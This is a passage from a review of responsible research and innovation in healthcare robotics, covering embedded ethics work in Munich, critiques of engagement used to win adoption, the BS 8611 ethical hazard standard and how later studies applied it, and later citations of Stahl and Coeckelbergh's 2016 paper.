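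The embedded team soon found fault with how the roboticists approached healthcare workers. At a nursing school and with a local care provider, the roboticists had shown videos, stressed that there was nothing to fear and let people operate a robot arm. The roboticists said they wanted feedback, but the sessions were mainly meant to get people to accept the robot. In response, the embedded team held a workshop where three roboticists and three nursing experts built Lego models of a future for healthcare robotics. The discussion turned to the values that should guide the design.

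The team later ran focus groups with healthcare workers and members of the public. The healthcare workers were more helpful than the public groups, which often ignored the modest scenarios they were given and talked about superintelligence or robots replacing all nurses. These digressions especially disappointed the roboticists, who had hoped for advice on GARMI.

The most concrete result was a data recorder for the robot. The lawyers had raised the issue of accountability after an accident, and the roboticists proposed the recorder as a way to reconstruct events. The focus groups led to a further requirement that nurses and older users, as well as engineers, be able to understand the record. The team therefore added a tool to visualize the data, and kept stored data to a minimum.

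This is better evidence for RRI than a change in attitudes would be, because the robot has a feature that came out of the collaboration. Still, Winfield and colleagues had already proposed a recorder for all robots, an "ethical black box" modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Roboticists could have adopted that idea without four years of embedded research. The Munich project added the effort to make the record readable for people without technical training, and this was the part that depended most on talking to them.

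The approach is demanding, as Breuer and colleagues acknowledge. Doctoral students found it harder to make time for joint work as they progressed through their degrees, since universities mostly reward work within a discipline. The team also had unusually strong support from its university. Like Lukkien and colleagues, they are evaluating their own project, and they had no similar robotics group without embedded researchers to compare it with.

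### Engagement that serves adoption

De Togni and colleagues, a group of social scientists and technology developers from Europe and East Asia, see the acceptance sessions in Munich as part of a wider pattern. In an open letter of January 2026, they argue that developers, policymakers and others often use RRI to get a technology adopted. Engagement then becomes a formality. Users often join when the product is nearly complete and they can change little. Scholars in Japan have complained of much the same problem under an older framework for studying the ethical, legal and social issues of technology.

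If they are right, a superficial exercise may be worse than none, because a team that has carried out interviews and workshops can present its robot as responsible. In the nursing home, managers could cite a survey as proof that residents support the night robot when it only asked which colour they liked.

The letter proposes four "pillars": reflexivity, adaptability, leadership and inclusion. Its recommendations include involving users before the design is settled, testing robots in real settings, planning for maintenance and keeping social scientists in the project throughout. Much of this is close to AREA, and the letter lists anticipation as part of leadership. Its emphasis on funders is more distinctive. Researchers find it hard to involve users before a grant begins or keep them involved after it ends, so De Togni and colleagues want funders to support longer and more flexible collaboration.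 That would address one cause of late engagement, but it would not help much where a company or a ministry has already decided it wants the robot.

The letter also gives the encouraging example of OriHime, a robot that people with disabilities control remotely, for instance to serve customers in a Tokyo café. Its maker has worked with disabled and chronically ill people from the start. Experienced operators suggest improvements, and users can now control the robot with their gaze. This happened in Japan, where the older framework is still standard, and the letter does not attribute it to RRI. Developers can evidently engage users well without RRI, which weakens the assumption that ethicists and engineers need it.

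Defenders of RRI can answer that engagement designed to win acceptance fails by RRI's own standard, since von Schomberg's definition requires innovators to respond to the people they consult. Jirotka and colleagues had themselves warned that people can misuse engagement for their own ends. This reply defends the ideal, but Stahl and Coeckelbergh's argument is about what researchers should do, so it also matters how often real projects meet that ideal. One way to check is to see whether the people consulted have any power over the outcome. If residents and night nurses had seats on the board that approves each stage of the night robot, and the board could refuse, the engineers would have to take their objections seriously.

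## How later work has used the paper

Two years after the 2016 paper, Stahl used its list of issues to judge a British standard for robots. Two Italian researchers used the same list in an article on cybersecurity. A group in Leuven, Belgium, cites the paper, among many others, in support of a set of questions about new health technology.

### Stahl's test of a British standard

The standard is the British Standards Institution's (BSI) *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually called BS 8611. BSI already had standards on the physical dangers of robots. BS 8611 covers ethical harm, meaning anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, such as stress, humiliation or addiction. In 2018 Stahl asked how far engineers who apply BS 8611 to care robots are putting RRI into practice.

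The main tool in BS 8611 is a table that links broad ethical issues to things an engineer can check. The issues may be societal, commercial, environmental or related to how people apply the robot. Under each issue, the table lists ethical hazards, which are sources of possible harm. The ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people encounter the hazard. For each risk, BSI suggests a mitigation and a way to validate it.

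For the robot that watches over nursing home residents at night, one hazard would be a loss of privacy, and the risk might be that residents feel watched in their own bedrooms. The engineers could mitigate it by having the robot detect movement without taking pictures. To validate this, they could ask residents after a month whether they still feel watched. Engineers need users for validation because it checks that the robot does what its users expect. BSI distinguishes this from verification, which only checks that the robot meets its specification.

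BSI also tells engineers to review the hazards with the people a robot might affect, and to consider misuse and the psychological effects of the robot breaking down. As a rule of thumb, a robot should not carry a higher risk than a person doing the same job. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude a lifting robot that drops patients slightly more often than two aides do, however many back injuries it prevents. But engineers must also weigh the risks of medical technology against its benefits, and that comparison could favor the robot.

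Stahl used the nine issues from 2016 as a first check on what a standard for care robots should cover. He concluded that BS 8611 broadly covers the usual subjects of robot ethics, but he did not compare the two lists item by item. Such a comparison looks roughly like this:

| Issue in the 2016 list | Nearest entry in the BS 8611 table |
|---|---|
| Replacing workers | Employment |
| "Cold" care | Dehumanisation of people in their relationship with robots |
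| Autonomy | Self-learning systems that exceed their remit |
| Roles and tasks | No close match |
| Responsibility | Appropriation of legal responsibility and authority |
| Deception | Deception, intentional or not; treating robots as human |
| Trust | Loss of trust; a robot's inappropriate "trust" in a human |
| Privacy | Privacy and confidentiality |
| Safety | Mostly left to other standards |

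The match is close, although neither entry on trust quite captures Stahl and Coeckelbergh's worry that patients would trust robots too much. BS 8611 also covers several topics that have no heading in the 2016 list, including equal access, informed consent, respect for different cultures and the environment. The list is therefore rather short for judging a standard, which could pass Stahl's check and still omit something important.

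### What Stahl approved and what he missed

Stahl judged BS 8611 favourably. Most roboticists know about the ethical debate and are happy to join in, but find it much harder to change their own work. They are used to following standards, so BS 8611 gives them a familiar way to do it. He especially liked its attention to misuse, because researchers tend to regard misuse as somebody else's problem. He also hoped that the section on verification and validation would push developers to find useful measures for RRI.

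Stahl's main complaint was that BSI lists norms without explaining what to do when they conflict. For example, protecting a patient's data may get in the way of caring for her, and a robot may do a job better than the person it would replace. BSI recommends weighing risks against benefits, but Stahl found very little about how to do this. He also wondered where the norms came from and who would keep the list of hazards up to date.

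Stahl distinguished two traditions of public engagement. In one, experts educate the public so that people will accept a technology. In the other, which RRI favours, experts and the people affected create the technology together. BSI recommends engagement but gives little guidance on how to do it, so a company could follow that advice by holding the kind of acceptance sessions the Munich roboticists held at first.

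Finally, an assessment of risks starts from a robot that somebody already wants to build. Stahl pointed out that it therefore gives no opportunity to ask what care is, or how much a society is willing to spend on its older people. These questions are close to the first group in the 2016 list, which concerns the whole vision behind healthcare robots. An engineer who lists "employment" in a table of hazards still cannot use the table to decide whether machines are the right response to a shortage of carers.

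Stahl thought this was a general problem with RRI rather than BSI's fault. RRI's supporters promote it in grand terms but then have to carry it out inside organisations with their own concerns, such as specific risks. He conceded that RRI may become poorer in practice as a result. This is a significant admission from an advocate, because the 2016 paper's case for RRI depends on what it can do in real projects. Stahl also acknowledged that he had analysed only the text of BS 8611 and had no evidence of how anyone used it, and he called for that evidence as the next step.

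### BS 8611 in use

McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, studied a robot that a European hospital was introducing in its radiology department. They first used an "ethics canvas", a tool for thinking critically about whom a technology affects and how, to identify 49 likely effects on stakeholders and 11 ways in which failure or misuse could disrupt the service. They drew up eight measures in response. They then applied the risk assessment from BS 8611, identified nine risks that they considered highly likely, and drew up eight more measures.

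So BS 8611 was useful even after careful work with the canvas. McGinn and colleagues found that the two tools complemented each other, the canvas working from the bottom up and BS 8611 from the top down. It is harder to tell how much BS 8611 would miss on its own, since they used the canvas first and might have found some of the same measures with BS 8611 alone.

Stahl also worried that engineers who had worked through the whole list would assume they had finished, though he thought the danger was small because the list is long. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, give some reason to take this danger more seriously. They adapted a safety engineering method in which a group applies guide words, such as "more", "late" or "opposite", to each function of a machine and asks what would happen if the function differed in that way from what the user expects.

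They tried this on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. One of its assumed functions was to notice from a person's face and activity that she might be lonely, and offer to set up a video call with a relative. The group recorded eleven ethical hazards for this function, two of which they could not find in BS 8611. In the first, a user whom Ari keeps treating as lonely begins to doubt her own feelings. In the second, she comes to think of company as a remedy for a bad mood rather than a pleasure in itself.

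The trial was small, and its only participants were the five authors, who had an interest in finding something new. BSI never presented its list as complete. But the hazards are plausible, and both come from thinking about a particular function in detail, which users of a general list have to do themselves.

Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, applied the same kind of risk assessment to an imaginary smart teddy bear. It led them to change the design, for instance by having the bear announce that it needs to sleep, and to reject some functions as too risky. In a Robohub article also titled *RoboTed*, Winfield warns that the process is subjective and may not reveal every risk. It depends on a team willing to imagine what could go wrong.

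### The 2023 edition

BSI replaced the 2016 edition in March 2023. According to BSI (2023), the new edition updates the table of hazards and changes the ethical guidelines and the section on verification and validation. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices*, the project page for the revision, explains that new types of robots had appeared since 2016, with new hazards, and that a committee had been collecting data on them. This answers Stahl's question about who would maintain the list, though the update took seven years. BSI also cautions there that its suggested mitigations may not be enough in every situation.

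It is less clear that the revision deals with Stahl's other criticisms. BSI's stated aim was to help users identify ethical risks better. A designer who must choose between a resident's privacy and her safety has already identified both risks and needs help with the choice. BSI revised the guidelines that Stahl criticized, but its description of the changes does not mention conflicts between norms, methods of engagement or the question of what care is.

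### Cybersecurity

Giansanti and Gulino reproduce the 2016 list almost unchanged, keeping all nine issues in their three groups but changing the heading of the last group. They present privacy and safety as traditional concerns of cybersecurity, whereas Stahl and Coeckelbergh had treated them as problems of information technology in general.

This suits privacy better than safety, since a heavy robot can crush someone without any attack on its software. However, Giansanti and Gulino use "cybersecurity" very broadly, to cover programming errors as well as sabotage, and harms such as the false relationship a patient might form with a robot pet. They even include the fact that computer scientists who try to build moral reasoning into robots often lack training in ethics. The broad definition helps them show how the issues are connected, but a hospital's security staff could hardly take charge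 of all of them.

Their article is more specific about attacks and the law. They sort attacks by whether the target is the robot's hardware, its built-in software or its communications. When they wrote, in 2021, three European laws were relevant to the cybersecurity of care robots, but none was designed for such machines. Two left much of the work to healthcare providers, although the robots on the market differed greatly in security. The third set up only a voluntary certification scheme. This adds to the issue of responsibility in the 2016 list, because a hospital might have to answer for weaknesses that the manufacturer built in.

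Giansanti and Gulino use the paper mainly as a convenient list of ethical issues. They take little from its argument for RRI beyond the claim that robot ethics is remote from practice.

### The Leuven question framework

Vandemeulebroucke, Denier and colleagues (2026), in *The Leuven Ethical Question Framework*, are closer to the paper's argument, though they say less about it. They offer a grid of questions for evaluating any new health technology, from gene therapy to robots. The grid combines the stages of design, development and use with four contexts, which range from the individual patient and her relationships to the whole world. It contains 59 questions, and another 16 general ones come up at every stage. The researchers developed the framework from a systematic review of earlier frameworks and a series of meetings with patient representatives, health professionals, engineers and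 policymakers.

The Leuven group cites Stahl and Coeckelbergh in three places. The first citation supports their observation that ethical evaluation has concentrated on technology already in use and has only recently extended to design and development, with responsible research and innovation (RRI) as one of the approaches. The second is for the idea of using questions to get stakeholders to deliberate, and the third is for following a technology through its life cycle. The paper is one of six references in the first and third places and one of ten in the second. All three are passing mentions that the group could remove without changing their argument.

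Their framework still shows where the paper's ideas can lead. Some of its questions are familiar, such as whether a technology relies on deception and what would justify that. Others go well beyond the 2016 list, such as those about the working conditions of the people who supply the raw materials. Users of the framework must also consider how they would withdraw a technology if the evidence no longer supported it. That question would have been useful to the Korean welfare centres that gave out robot dolls on two-year contracts.

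The group also suggests how to handle the conflicts that Stahl found missing from BS 8611. All relevant stakeholders should take part, give relevant reasons, make those reasons public and be ready to revise their conclusions. If nurses want a night robot and residents don't, these conditions would give them a fair way to argue about it, though the framework deliberately does not prescribe a decision.

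### Citations and influence

Stahl built part of a study on the list, while the Leuven group mention the paper only in passing, but a citation count would treat these three works alike. Stahl's study is little evidence of the paper's influence on other people, because he co-wrote the paper. He also co-wrote three of the six works in the Leuven group's first set of references, which suggests that the group were drawing on a body of RRI research more than on this paper.

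None of the three works disputes the paper or shows that it changed how anyone builds or uses a robot. Giansanti and Gulino's article is good evidence that researchers outside Stahl and Coeckelbergh's circle found the paper's list of worries useful, but many of those worries were already familiar from Sparrow and Sparrow and others.

The paper may also have influenced work that does not cite it. In *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues (2020) discuss robots whose control systems imitate the brain. They recommend RRI, use the AREA framework and want ethicists to work with the engineers, much as Stahl and Coeckelbergh had proposed. Stahl is a co-author, but the article does not cite the 2016 paper.

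*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025), an article on which ethical framework should govern humanlike care robots, does not cite the paper either. Tamir considers AI ethics, robot ethics, bioethics and the ethics of care, but not RRI. Tamir finds all four inadequate and proposes a new "ethics of techno-care". One of Tamir's objections to robot ethics is that "autonomy" there usually means the robot's independence, not the patient's control over her own life, and this objection also applies to the 2016 list.
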